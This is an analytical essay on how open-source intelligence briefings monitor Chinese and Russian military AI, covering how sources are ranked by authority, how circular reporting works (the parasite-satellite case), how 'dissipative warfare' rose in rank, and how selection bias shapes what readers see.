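# Open-source intelligence briefings as a way to monitor foreign military AI

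## What an open-source military briefing contains

An open-source military briefing is a short periodical on foreign armed forces that analysts compile from newspapers, official websites, broadcasts, journals and other public material. Army research offices and think tanks publish them, usually in English. For a typical entry, an analyst picks a foreign article, translates part of it and adds a few paragraphs on what it means. The readers are soldiers, officials and scholars who want to know what people in another country write about their own forces but can't read the language or don't have time to.

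AI has become a regular subject of these briefings. Armed forces are building it into drones and into decision-support systems, which are software that gathers and analyses data and suggests options to a commander. Some of this work brings safety-relevant changes, meaning ones that alter the risk of accident, unintended escalation or loss of human control. One example would be an army no longer requiring a person to approve each strike. Governments have little reason to report such changes to their rivals, so outsiders have to look for traces in public material, and it is an open question whether briefings could catch them. Most of the evidence comes from American institutions studying China and Russia, and analysts in Delhi or Paris might well choose other texts and draw other lessons.

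### The parts of an item

Open-source intelligence is analysis that answers a decision-maker's question from information that anyone may lawfully obtain. People tend to forget that it has to answer a question. A Russian newspaper article about drones is only public information until someone uses it, usually with other material, to answer a question such as "Are Russian drones choosing their own targets yet?"

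Each item in a briefing consists of a source reference, a translated excerpt and a commentary by the analyst. The US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office explained how to write such items in its 2013 guidelines for contributors to its journal, *OE Watch*. ("OE" stands for operational environment, the Army's term for the conditions in which its forces would have to operate.) Contributors were still working in much the same way twelve years later, as Issue 9 of *OE Watch* (2025) shows.

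Under the guidelines, contributors begin with a source from outside the United States, which need not be in a foreign language or come from the country the item is about. Four of the first eight items in Issue 9 quote texts that were already in English: two from the Japanese outlet Nikkei Asia, one from the Russian state agency Sputnik and one from the Norwegian site The Barents Observer. The item on Taiwan's undersea cables still offers a foreign perspective, but it quotes Taiwanese officials secondhand, through a Japanese outlet.

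Next the contributor translates a short passage, which should be representative of the whole article. An excerpt could easily consist of the most alarming lines in a dull text, and a reader who sees only the item could not tell. Ellipses mark where the contributor has cut text, but not how much.

The full reference lets readers who doubt an excerpt check the original. In *OE Watch* it normally gives the author, the title in the original language and in English, the outlet with a brief description, the date and a web address. References also help readers spot circular reporting, where several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from a single source.

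The commentary follows and runs to about three paragraphs. The contributor explains who is speaking, supplies background that foreign readers lack and says why the matter deserves attention. The Army's guidelines rule out policy advice. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, also publishes no policy recommendations and wants new information grounded in local sources, according to its *China Brief Submission Guidelines*. Excluding advice helps guard against bias, because an analyst who is arguing for a new anti-drone gun has a motive to look for evidence that drones are dangerous.

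The last rule, that the contributor should not supply an "answer" where a source is ambiguous, is the hardest to keep. Lionel Beehner keeps to it in his Issue 9 item on a planned Russian rival to the Starlink satellite network. He reports what Sputnik claims for the system, mentions sanctions and Russia's weak satellite industry, and leaves its feasibility open. Cindy Hurst goes further with a Chinese article about one brigade whose soldiers swap sides in training exercises. She concludes that the change is "a significant step" in the army's effort to make its training realistic, then adds that the method could matter if other units adopt it. The second statement is much safer, since the article describes a single brigade still trying the method out.

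An item of this kind only partly fits the definition of open-source intelligence, because it doesn't answer a particular question that someone has asked. The Foreign Military Studies Office says it favours topics that are "understudied or unconsidered", and it offers *OE Watch* as an extra dimension to its readers' thinking. This is a sensible way to widen a reader's view, but it works poorly for following one development over time, because a subject that an analyst covers in March may never come up again.

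### One item taken apart

"Russian Perspective on Human Component of Drone Warfare", by Chuck Bartles in Issue 9, has all the standard parts and deals directly with AI. Its source is an opinion article in the Russian daily *Izvestiya* by Dmitry Kuzyakin, a professional drone maker.

According to the reference, the article appeared on 5 September 2025. The file of Issue 9 is dated 31 December, so the item took nearly four months to reach its audience. That is a long delay in a war where, by Kuzyakin's own account, the advantage goes to whoever first surprises the other side with something new.

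In the reference, the English title describes Kuzyakin as chief designer of the "Central Design Bureau of the Russian Aerospace Industry", and Bartles adds in his commentary that Kuzyakin is also chief executive of a drone manufacturer, the Center of Integrated Unmanned Solutions. The Russian title gives the first organization only as ЦКБР, which is also the abbreviation of the manufacturer's Russian name, *Tsentr kompleksnykh bespilotnykh resheniy*. The two posts are probably one. If so, the English text gives the head of a company a senior job in what sounds like a state design bureau. Readers can spot this easy mistake only because the format includes the original title.

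The excerpt runs to about 440 words. Kuzyakin argues that people, not drones, are fighting the war, because someone steers each drone by radio or an optical link. Shooting down a drone helps for only a few minutes, until the next one arrives. Disabling the crew helps for much longer, so he writes that methodical work is under way to find and suppress operators. He praises the engineers who prepare and modify the equipment and who have to understand things like the polarisation of radio waves. He says Russia is "undoubtedly leading" in the race for knowledge. He mentions AI once, near the end, where he writes that there is no place for AI "terminators" or fictional "combat robots". An ellipsis follows that sentence, so the item doesn't show whether he went on to explain what he meant or changed the subject.

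Bartles's commentary is about half as long, at some 210 words, and mentions AI three times. He opens the argument with Western "speculation and angst" about AI replacing drone operators, a framing of his own that isn't in the excerpt. He then writes that soldiers have to maintain equipment and adjust tactics in the field, and that AI cannot fully and independently do this. Kuzyakin makes the point about soldiers, but the claim about AI is not in the lines Bartles translated. It may be true, and it may appear in a part of the article he left out. Bartles also writes that Kuzyakin suggests forces should make drone crews a priority target, but the excerpt describes this as already happening.

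In the issue's executive summary, Kuzyakin "pushes back against the dominance of AI in drone warfare". With each step away from the Russian text, AI takes up a larger share of the story. None of these changes is outrageous, and an American editor has good reason to lead with the subject American readers care about. But someone who read only the summary would think Kuzyakin had written an article about AI.

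Kuzyakin also has a commercial interest. Bartles describes his company as a significant supplier of drones for the war in Ukraine but does not discuss how this might affect his argument. The claim that human crews win battles and that robots will not replace them suits a firm that supplies those crews. A competitor selling automatic target recognition would have a motive to argue the opposite. Kuzyakin may still be right, and he presumably knows a good deal about how crews use his products, but his interest makes his article weak evidence about where the Russian armed forces as a whole are going. The article is also not an authoritative source, meaning one that states its institution's position rather than its author's opinion.

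*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), points in a different direction. It concludes that Russia treats unmanned systems and AI as two overarching priorities and is moving step by step towards autonomous decision-making, particularly at the front line. Both accounts can be right, because Kuzyakin is describing who does the work now and CSIS is describing a trend. Someone who read only the *OE Watch* item would have seen just Kuzyakin's account, which is the more reassuring of the two.

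### Neighbouring formats

Several other kinds of publication look similar and support different conclusions.

A full translation gives the reader the whole text. For Kuzyakin's, it would fill the six gaps marked by ellipses, including the one after his remark on robots. But a full translation takes more work, and a reader without background may not know that the author sells drones.

A topical newsletter covers more ground in less depth. CNA, a research organisation in Virginia that works largely for the US government, ran one on Russia. Issue 21 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) summarises Russian-language reports under fixed headings for governance, military and security, corporate developments, education, and international collaboration. Fixed headings make change easier to spot, because the editors have to look at the same fields every time and readers can see when a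 fortnight was quiet. CNA describes the newsletters and the final report that followed them as a foundation for judging later Russian developments. This is close to a baseline, a dated record against which analysts measure later change. Because the newsletter summarises its sources, readers don't see the original wording.

The same trade-off appears in the newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. In *PLA Watch*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) summarise recent news and then give their own interpretation under a separate label. One entry brings together two broadcasts by the state television network CCTV, a manufacturer's claims for a microwave weapon against drones, and rival Chinese and Taiwanese statements about a drone flight. An *OE Watch* item, tied to one or two articles, could not combine this many sources. Morris and colleagues conclude that China's armed forces have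 written drone warfare into their annual training requirements, but their summary describes one naval unit practising against attack drones at the start of the 2026 training cycle. The broadcast may have mentioned a general requirement, but because the newsletter paraphrases it instead of translating an excerpt, readers have to find the broadcast to check.

In a dataset study, researchers collect hundreds or thousands of records by a stated rule and count them. This approach suits military purchasing. A request for proposal (RFP) is a published call for bids, which shows what a buyer wants, not what it has, and a contract award notice records that a supplier has won a contract. Counting such notices over several years can show whether a kind of purchase is becoming more common, which a single briefing item cannot do, however well chosen. But the count gives little information about what any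 one contract was for.

A classified estimate draws on agents, intercepted communications, satellite images and public material, so analysts can check a newspaper's claim against secret evidence. Outsiders see at most an unclassified version, such as the annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. That document makes broad judgements, for instance that armed conflict is becoming more common around the world, but gives no references that readers could use to check them. Readers of *OE Watch* get thin evidence but can inspect all of it.

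### Where the format comes from

The United States began to monitor foreign broadcasts systematically in 1941, through what became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. Its wartime analysts tried to infer enemy intentions from propaganda, and scholars later checked how often they were right. The service translated foreign press and radio for decades, and outsiders could read much of its output until the government ended public access at the end of 2013. There have since been proposals to revive such a service.

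The Foreign Military Studies Office, which produces *OE Watch*, began with a narrower focus. By its own account, the Army officially established it in 1986 as the Soviet Army Studies Office, to learn about the Soviet Army mainly from that army's own writings and to share the results in unclassified form. Academics worked there alongside Foreign Area Officers, who are officers trained in a particular region. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the office took its present name and expanded its work to the rest of the world. It describes its field as what "they think they think". This also describes the method's limit, since professional writings are good evidence of what officers believe and argue about but much weaker evidence of what equipment they have.

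A library record for *Operational Environment Watch* (2011) lists 2011 as the journal's first year. The office was long part of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, whose name still appeared on Issue 7 of *OE Watch* (2025), in a file dated 16 September. By Issue 8 of *Operational Environment Watch* (2025), in a file dated 17 December, the office was part of the intelligence staff of a new Transformation and Training Command. Issue 8 came three months after Issue 7, and Issue 9 followed two weeks later, so a gap of several weeks between issues does not show that foreign armies have become less active.

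*OE Watch* survived the reorganisation and had published its second issue of 2026 by early April, but it is unclear whether it continued through the autumn. CNA's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, has probably ended. The biweekly series reached at least a 23rd issue, but CNA's page for it now refers to a "final report and preceding biweekly newsletters", and no 2026 issue has turned up. Asia Society's *PLA Watch*, which appears to be the newest of the three, moved to a new Substack page in early 2026. *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?* (Mattis and Nye, 5 October 2026) raises the same concern about continuity at another American service, the Air Force. An irregular or discontinued series is a serious problem for a reader who wants to compare this year with last year, however good the individual items are.

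### The PLA, intelligentization and military AI programmes

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. It includes the navy, air force and missile force as well as the army. Much of its writing on AI centres on *zhinenghua* (智能化), usually translated as "intelligentization", which means modernising its forces with AI and related technologies.

The Chinese term *zhinenghua* can be translated as "intelligent" as well as "intelligentization", so an English reader who searches only for the longer word would miss some uses of it. Morris and colleagues report, for example, that *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, uses the term when it describes the current shift in equipment as "unmanned", "intelligent" and "clustered". *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, traces one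 practical effect of the idea. It links the PLA's talk of a "new military revolution" to its interest in drone swarms, and says the PLA has discussed since at least 2020 how a single command post might coordinate dozens of drones at once. Morris and colleagues also cite a January 2026 CCTV report of a test by the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones while software divided the tasks among them.

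Discussion and testing are different stages of adoption. The stages describe how far a capability has come: discussed, researched, requested, contracted, tested, fielded or used in combat. Chinese state television reported the test and has a strong incentive to show the system at its best. Even so, unlike an essay praising intelligentization, its report gives an institution, an activity and a number that analysts could compare with later claims.

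A military AI programme is an effort by an armed force, or a supplier working for one, to develop, buy or use AI for a military task. The task may be steering a drone, picking out targets, sorting reports in a headquarters or predicting when a truck will break down. By this definition, the university's swarm test is part of a programme. Kuzyakin names no system, buyer or trial, so his article is not part of one, although it may help an analyst understand such programmes.

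In practice the boundary is blurred in both China and Russia because civilian and military work overlap. ISW's analysts note that Chinese commercial drone companies invest heavily in AI-controlled swarms and assist military development under the state's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian technology towards military use. In Russia, according to CSIS, official strategies usually describe drones and AI as civilian or dual-use. A subsidy for farm drones might be unrelated to the war or might fund a factory that supplies it.

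Software widens the overlap further. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes how Russia makes up for weaknesses in its own language technology by taking open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from American, Chinese and European developers and adapting them inside closed military systems. Because the military programme begins with the adaptation of a civilian model, an analyst who watched only for Russian-built models would miss it.

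## Judging who is speaking and with what authority

Suppose an analyst finds the sentence "AI systems will select targets without waiting for an operator" in a Chinese text. In a regulation of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, it would be a startling order. In a PLA textbook, it would be something officers have to learn. In a signed essay in *PLA Daily*, it would be one person's argument that an editor was willing to print. In a journal article, it would be a proposal or a forecast, and in a company brochure, a selling point. On a commercial platform such as WeChat, it would show only that someone had posted it.

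All six look alike in translation. English readers can't see where on the page an article ran, and few would recognise the author's name or academy, so the analyst has to tell them how much weight to give the text. Specialists rank texts partly from experience and don't always agree, but the usual order is clear enough to describe.

### Chinese texts

Regulations rank first because people in the PLA have to obey them. Xinhua, the state news agency, released the Regulations on Military Theory Work on 22 January 2026, and they took effect on 1 March, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*. They cover, among other things, who manages military theory and how theorists publish their work. They are strong evidence of what the leadership wants from its theorists, but they don't show whether the academies comply. The regulations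 that tell units how to fight would matter most for human control of weapons, but they are mostly secret.

Textbooks rank next. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*, whose 2020 edition came from the PLA's National Defense University. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads that edition as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. "Doctrinal" is a strong word for a textbook, because armies use "doctrine" for the principles that officially guide how their forces fight. A textbook shows what a leading academy teaches, and officers may well act on what they learned, but it is not an order. The PLA's Academy of Military Sciences also publishes a book with the same title, so the title alone doesn't show which institution produced the text.

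How much weight a signed article deserves depends heavily on who signed it. In May 2023, two articles on the future of war appeared within a week of each other. Wang Ronghui, a former associate professor at a PLA academy for armoured forces, wrote one for *PLA Daily*'s military forum. General Wang Haijiang, who led the PLA's Western Theatre Command, wrote the other for the front page of an official newspaper, as Malay Mail (2023) reported. The general wanted AI and other new technology worked into conventional tactics before any confrontation with the West. He commanded troops and could change how they trained, so the same statement would deserve more attention from him than from Wang Ronghui, although even a theatre commander doesn't set policy for the whole PLA.

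An article in *PLA Daily* does not necessarily represent the army's view, as two essays on the paper's forum page show. In an essay of 11 February in PLA Daily (2020), the author contrasts older "human in the loop" warfare with an intelligentized kind that has data in the loop. On 7 May, PLA Daily (2020) published on the same page, under the same editor, an author's warning that human supervision may weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. An analyst who had read only one of these essays could report that the PLA welcomes automation, or that it dreads it. The February phrase is also less radical than it sounds, because it introduces a passage on reconnaissance, not on who decides to fire. In that passage, the author wants machines to do most of the work of cleaning data and recognising patterns, with people assisting.

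Journals range from engineering periodicals to enthusiasts' magazines, so an analyst has to explain which kind a text comes from. Zhang (2024), in *U.S.-Philippine Military Cooperation in the South China Sea*, discusses how China could respond to security cooperation between Washington and Manila. The article first ran in a Chinese magazine, *Naval & Merchant Ships*. In the introduction to its translation, the US Naval War College needs only two sentences to warn that these are one author's views and explain that they are worth considering because the journal is influential.

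A text is more valuable when its circulation is restricted, because the author is writing for colleagues and not for the public, but it can still be a proposal rather than policy. In *Total War on Taipei*, Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026) describe a concept for capturing the city that PLA researchers distributed through restricted military channels in March 2025, but label it "not yet doctrine".

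### Russian texts

In Russia, the president signs the most authoritative public documents, such as the 2014 Military Doctrine and the 2019 national AI strategy. The term "military doctrine" therefore refers to a particular state document, so an article cannot be Russian military doctrine. Defence Ministry orders and combat manuals are also binding, but outsiders see few of the important ones. Below them in authority are the General Staff Academy's textbooks, followed by the ministry's newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, and its theoretical journal, *Voyennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), where officers debate at length.

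An article by a senior officer deserves close reading, but the officer's rank does not make it a plan. In 2013 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, published an article on how war was changing. Many Western analysts later mistook it for a blueprint, which they called the "Gerasimov doctrine". Mark Galeotti, the British scholar who coined the phrase, apologised for it in 2018.

Manufacturers rank lower. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reports that the Russian firm ZALA's Z-16E reconnaissance drone now uses machine vision to detect, identify and track targets automatically. His references lead to trade-press coverage of the 2025 Dubai Airshow, where ZALA was showing export models. That coverage is decent evidence of what the company offers foreign buyers, but the version that Russian units fly may be better or worse, and airshows don't test the software against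 camouflage or jamming. The *Izvestiya* article by Kuzyakin, a drone maker, belongs near this level too, although it ran in a national newspaper.

Posts on platforms such as Telegram rank lowest. But some Russian war bloggers spend time with front-line units and see equipment that no official will discuss, though they depend on those units for access. In wartime, a brigade may change how it uses a weapon long before anyone rewrites the manual, so a low-ranking text can be more up to date than a higher-ranking one.

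Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025) compares Chinese and Russian writing on AI and military power. Such a comparison is fairest between texts of similar rank, which the table sets side by side.

| Kind of text | China | Russia | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Central Military Commission regulation | Presidential decree, Defence Ministry order | What the leadership requires | Whether units comply |
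| Textbook | *The Science of Military Strategy* | General Staff Academy textbook | What officers learn | Current orders, equipment in service |
| Signed essay | *PLA Daily* forum | *Krasnaya Zvezda* | What an author may argue in public | Agreed policy |
| Journal article | *Naval & Merchant Ships*, engineering journals | *Voyennaya Mysl* | What specialists propose or study | What the armed forces have adopted |
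| Company brochure | Maker's catalogue | ZALA's airshow publicity | What a firm wants to sell | Performance, domestic purchases |
| Post on a commercial platform | WeChat article | Telegram channel | A lead to follow, sometimes an eyewitness account | Anything, until someone traces it |

### Grading a source with a letter and a number

Intelligence staffs in NATO countries use a more formal system, often called the Admiralty Code after its origins in British naval intelligence. They grade the source's reliability with a letter: A for completely reliable, B for usually reliable, C for fairly reliable, D for not usually reliable and E for unreliable. They grade the credibility of the information with a number: 1 if other sources confirm it, 2 if it is probably true, 3 if possibly true, 4 if doubtful and 5 if improbable. F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge, so an F6 report from a new source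 may turn out to be excellent. Analysts should choose the letter and the number separately, because reliable sources make mistakes and unreliable ones are sometimes right.

Xinhua announced that the theory regulations would take effect on 1 March. Xinhua is a propaganda outlet, but it rarely gets the text or date of a state regulation wrong, so a B for reliability is fair. The information itself is probably a 2. A 1 would be hard to justify without independent confirmation, and other Chinese papers that carry the news are likely to be reprinting Xinhua.

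On 5 January 2001, the Hong Kong newspaper *Xing Dao Daily* claimed that China had finished ground tests of a "parasitic microsatellite" that could attach itself to an enemy satellite and disable it on command. An analyst who remembered the *Xing Dao* as a staid paper might have rated the report C3, which means that the source is fairly reliable and the information is possibly true. Small satellites existed, China was interested in such weapons, and nothing in the story was physically absurd.

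Neither the letter grade for a source's reliability nor the number grade for a claim's credibility shows how much authority a text has. The February 2020 essay in *PLA Daily* is a forecast, which nobody can confirm yet, so its claim about data in the loop gets a 6. The same forecast posted online by a teenager would also get a 6. The letters would differ, but they reflect each source's record for accuracy, not whether the author speaks for anyone. An outlet also gets one letter for all subjects, although Xinhua is much more reliable on the dates of regulations than on the performance of Chinese missiles. A 1 is only as reliable as the analyst's check that the confirming sources are independent, and the grade doesn't document that check.

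### The parasite satellite

The *Xing Dao* story reached the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on Chinese military power. Gregory Kulacki and David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, went looking for where it came from. Kulacki and Wright (2004), in *A Military Intelligence Failure?*, reconstruct a chain that runs as follows:

1. In August 1999 engineers from Tsinghua University in Beijing presented two small imaging satellites at a conference in the United States. One weighed 50 kilograms and the other 5. They had worked on them with the University of Surrey in Britain.
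2. In October 2000 Hong Chaofei, a self-described "military enthusiast" in a small town in Anhui province, posted an article about a parasite satellite on a Chinese military website. His description closely resembled the Tsinghua satellites, plus a short paragraph on how the device would attach itself to its target.
3. In January 2001 the *Xing Dao Daily* published its version. Its editors had tidied up the prose, but the facts came in Hong's order and several passages matched his, character for character.
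4. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated the newspaper article for American intelligence agencies.
5. In July 2002 the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre, cited the article in a review of Chinese space capabilities.
6. In July 2003 the Pentagon told Congress that, according to a Hong Kong newspaper, China had "developed and tested" the weapon. It added that it could not confirm this.
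7. In May 2004 it cited the same article again, now with the details that China had tested the system on the ground and would soon do so in space. This was the only source it named in the report's section on space.

By then a search would have turned up plenty of apparent support. Kulacki and Wright counted more than 70 versions of the story on Chinese-language sites, and all of them seemed to go back to Hong or his original post. A Federation of American Scientists report quotes a passage that attributes the *Xing Dao* story to "Chinese sources", in the plural. This is typical of circular reporting, in which citations accumulate without any new witnesses.

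In February 2003 Hong published an update that treated American worries about Chinese space weapons as a sign that China was almost ready to deploy the satellite. He was using the American reaction to support his own story.

American readers had another reason to believe him. Early press reports confused the larger Tsinghua satellite with SNAP-1, a 6.5-kilogram British satellite launched on the same rocket. SNAP-1 could manoeuvre close to another spacecraft, as a parasite satellite would need to, and some journalists had reported that the Chinese satellite could do this.

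The least certain step in the reconstruction is the one from the newspaper to the Pentagon, which never named its Hong Kong source. Kulacki and Wright identified it from the date, the subject and the unusual phrase "parasitic microsatellite", which match well. The rest of their case depends on copied wording and on Hong's very poor record. His website also described a "scaring bow" that would make fighter pilots think an enemy had locked on to them, and a Chinese plan to answer an American nuclear launch by attacking England, France and Russia as well. Anyone who traced the *Xing Dao* article this far would have to regrade it from C3 to about E4, unreliable and doubtful.

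The two researchers also searched a Chinese database of more than ten million articles for the term "parasite satellite". They found it once, in a speculative sentence about the distant future. That result would not rule out a secret programme, and they took no position on whether China was developing such a weapon. They objected that Congress was receiving a hobbyist's story as intelligence.

A Pentagon spokesman defended the reporting to the *Washington Post*, and a blogger mocks that defense in Arms Control Wonk's *Chinese parasitic micro satellite 2*. A year later Kulacki and Wright (2005) noted that the Pentagon had withdrawn the claim but still held that China intended to deploy anti-satellite weapons. The Pentagon was right to worry about such weapons, since China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in January 2007, but Hong's story had not helped to predict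 this.

### How "dissipative warfare" rose in rank

Wang Ronghui, the former associate professor, set out the idea of "dissipative warfare" (耗散战) in his *PLA Daily* essay of 9 May 2023 and returned to it on 10 September 2025. The idea's standing needs checking, because English-language writers have described it as anything from a theory to a doctrine.

K. Tristan Tang analysed both essays in the Jamestown Foundation's *Dissipative Warfare*, nine days after the second one appeared. According to Tang, Wang borrows the idea of entropy, or disorder, from physics and argues that a side wins by keeping its own system in order while increasing disorder in the enemy's, until the enemy can no longer fight as a whole. Wang thinks the advantage is moving from population, minerals and factories, which matter most in a war of attrition, to information, algorithms and networks, and to whoever can sense,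 decide, act and evaluate the result fastest. The method involves less bloodshed and more political isolation, economic blockade and diplomatic pressure, and the PLA could also use it in peacetime.

Tang acknowledges that Wang's current post is unclear and that no other discussion of the concept had appeared in open sources. The article's subtitle accordingly calls it a "potential" new strategy, and the summary describes the PLA as "likely" to adopt it "to some degree", but the conclusion calls adoption "highly likely".

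Tang's evidence doesn't support the stronger wording. Tang argues that the leadership at least hasn't rejected the concept, because *PLA Daily* printed two essays on it more than two years apart. But both essays are by the same man, and by Tang's count the forum has run about 130 articles on AI since 2023. Tang also finds Wang's theory more complete than its rivals and a good fit with the strategic standards in the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*. But a former PLA lecturer would probably write to fit the standard textbook whether or not anyone planned to adopt his idea.

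The concept came to seem more official as other writers repeated it. In the summary of the article, Tang writes that the strategy "reflects a broader emphasis on intelligentized warfare within the PLA", then lists priorities, such as putting algorithms and systemic disruption ahead of population and industrial capacity. In the body of the article, Tang attributes these views to Wang. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, a later digest, presents almost the same list as the PLA's own priorities. Tang's loose wording made this mistake easy to make. Jamestown's article on the 2026 theory regulations is more careful, and only advises observers to watch for changes in concepts and doctrine, "including ideas such as dissipative warfare".

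*Tension in the South China Sea*, a sponsored article from the Information Professionals Association, goes much further. Its author claims that dissipative warfare is "moving into practice" and sees it in China's recent behaviour towards Japan. But a theory that covers political, economic and diplomatic pressure in war and peace would fit almost any dispute between two states. The author also attributes the Jamestown analysis to Wang himself and drops the word "potential", which presents an outside analyst's cautious label as a Chinese military writer's description of his own strategy.

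Ruzic's article followed on 28 August 2026 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. In the abstract he refers to "Chinese-language doctrine on dissipative warfare", and in the text he writes that Wang's essays set out "a doctrine of intelligentized conflict". He might mean "doctrine" loosely, as a body of thought, but he also concludes that "Chinese planners" are designing around Western rules for military AI. He cites no planner for the concept, only Wang's two essays, Tang's article and the 2020 textbook. Tang had already used all the same Chinese texts. The textbook can't be an endorsement of Wang's essays, because it came out three years before the first of them, and Tang cites it only as a standard to compare them with.

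The concept had gained status by the time it reached the Army War College from Beijing, but no new Chinese evidence justified the change. The PLA may still adopt the idea, but an analyst today could safely call it one author's proposal, which the PLA's newspaper has printed twice.

Ruzic also writes that Wang's framework treats the time Western forces spend on human review, certification and audits as an opening to exploit. Tang's summary doesn't mention human review. The point may come from Wang's essays, which Ruzic cites in Chinese, but for this passage he cites Tang and the textbook. The claim is worth checking against the originals because it matters for safety. An army that believed its rival had built a doctrine around such delays would have a reason to shorten them. Ruzic recommends that ethical review boards for battlefield tests decide within 72 hours instead of six months, while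 keeping meaningful human oversight.

Ruzic's own article also needs to be labeled as unofficial opinion, because the disclaimer in *Parameters* describes its articles that way. A Chinese analyst who reported his views as those of the US Army would be making the same mistake.

Overstating a source's authority is a common mistake. The Washington Times (2026) called a Chinese article on the future of air warfare an "internal Chinese military report", then explained in the next paragraph that the PLA's newspaper had published it. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which had translated the article, found that it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The newspaper's editors had certainly approved it, but in 2020 they also published two quite different attitudes to human control within three months, so their approval does not show that an article states the PLA's settled view.

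### Why low-ranking texts still matter

Sources below the textbooks are still worth reading, because officials write regulations to give orders and have little reason to list in public what isn't working. Less authoritative writers do discuss these problems. An older article in War on the Rocks, an American online journal, describes the Chinese military as opaque about its AI strategy but finds a continuing debate among its members over how AI will transform war.

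The May 2020 essay in PLA Daily, the army's own newspaper, is a good example of what a reader would miss. Its author argues that states will take risks with unreliable AI because none dares fall behind, and calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off. The author also warns that several AI systems on one battlefield may interfere with one another and cause accidents. Poisoned data can mislead them, a weakness that PLA writers on "anti-AI operations" hope to exploit in an enemy's systems. Faster decisions leave less time to respond and make striking first more tempting. These concerns closely match those of Western researchers.

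The passage is also very general. It refers to "some countries" and great powers, but doesn't name a Chinese system that has failed or a PLA unit that has removed human supervision. It is good evidence that writers were allowed to discuss the risk in 2020, but poor evidence of what the PLA did about it. An author writing for a public newspaper may also want to reassure foreign readers.

Technical writing can be more specific. After dismissing Hong's website, Kulacki and Wright recommended Chinese journal articles on electronic attacks against satellites and on controlling groups of small satellites automatically, as well as a Chinese officer's doctoral dissertation on space operations. None of these binds the PLA, but their authors knew the subject, and an analyst could follow their references to see who else was working on it.

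## Selecting, excerpting and translating

An analyst who can rank a text still has to select it from thousands, cut it to a few paragraphs and translate those into English before the commentary begins. A reader who knows no Chinese or Russian sees very little of this work.

### Which text

Suppose that over a year a briefing carries ten items in which Chinese officers argue that machines should choose targets by themselves. If the journals the analyst follows printed 20 articles on the subject that year, half of them took this view, and opinion may be shifting. If they printed 2,000, the ten make up 0.5% and may reflect only a fringe view. The reader cannot tell these cases apart from the ten items alone, and briefings hardly ever give the number of articles from which the analyst chose.

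Counting items from year to year doesn't solve this problem. If the number of alarming items rises from ten to twenty, officers may have changed their views, or the editor may have hired someone interested in drones. The available space also affects the count. Issue 7 of *OE Watch* has nineteen items, six of them on China, and an editor with room for six will fill that space however much the PLA did that month.

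The Foreign Military Studies Office prefers "understudied or unconsidered" topics, which biases the sample further. An article that repeats what every officer already accepts is better evidence of what the PLA thinks than a startling one, but it makes a poor briefing item. In Issue 7, Cindy Hurst writes that the PLA "is focusing heavily on anti-AI operations", meaning efforts to deceive or disable an enemy's AI. She cites one article from *PLA Daily* and one on the commercial platform Tencent. She may be right, but two articles are too few to establish a heavy focus.

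Gregory Kulacki, who helped trace the parasite-satellite story, checked how much Chinese writing on anti-satellite weapons there was to select from. In *Lost in Translation*, Kulacki (2006) reports that a search of a Chinese digital archive for "antisatellite" returned more than 1,500 articles published since 1994. Many summarised or commented on American reports, and others mentioned the weapons only in passing. Someone who picked ten of these articles could have made China look obsessed with either shooting down satellites or following American military thinking, depending on which ten they chose.

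In January 2001, a US commission on space security quoted what it took for a report by the Xinhua news agency, which said that attacking American space systems might be "an irresistible and most tempting choice" for countries that could never win with tanks and planes. Kulacki found that the text was an essay by a junior officer, Wang Hucheng, in an opinion magazine that Xinhua owns. Most of it had nothing to do with space. Wang had also taken all the American weaknesses he described from American sources, so the commission presented the Pentagon's own worries as Chinese intentions.

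Analysts who choose texts for their striking quotations can also overlook technical articles that point to real progress. In 2000 the Pentagon told Congress that nobody had identified a specific Chinese programme for anti-satellite lasers, and it cited press articles as signs of interest. Kulacki found 50 articles from the same one-year period that contained the Chinese terms for both "laser" and "ASAT" (anti-satellite). In one, a technician at a research institute in Jinzhou discussed beam steering and adaptive optics in enough detail to suggest that China had tested comparable technology by April 1999.

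Which books reach English readers depends partly on what sells. Two Chinese officers wrote *Unrestricted Warfare* in 1999. Its 2002 American edition had a cover linking it to terrorism, and many Americans took it for a military manual. Kulacki cites the Harvard scholar Alastair Johnston, who pointed out that the two were political officers whose main job was to write reportage about army life. *The Science of Military Strategy* carries far more authority, but the 2013 edition had no public English translation when the Federation of American Scientists posted the Chinese text, according to its *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*.

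Deciding in advance what to count helps a good deal. CSIS's *China’s Carriers Increasingly Venture Beyond the First Island Chain* does this for China's first two aircraft carriers, the *Liaoning* and the *Shandong*. The first island chain is the line of islands that separates China's near seas from the open Pacific. Observers spotted the two ships beyond it for a combined 58 days in 2025, up from 32 in 2024. The count misses days when nobody saw the ships, but it includes uneventful days, and readers can compare it with next year's. When an editor does choose an item for its looks, a plain label is useful. Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #23* (2026) describes Chinese concept aircraft, including one supposedly able to fly outside the atmosphere, and adds that nobody has demonstrated any of these capabilities.

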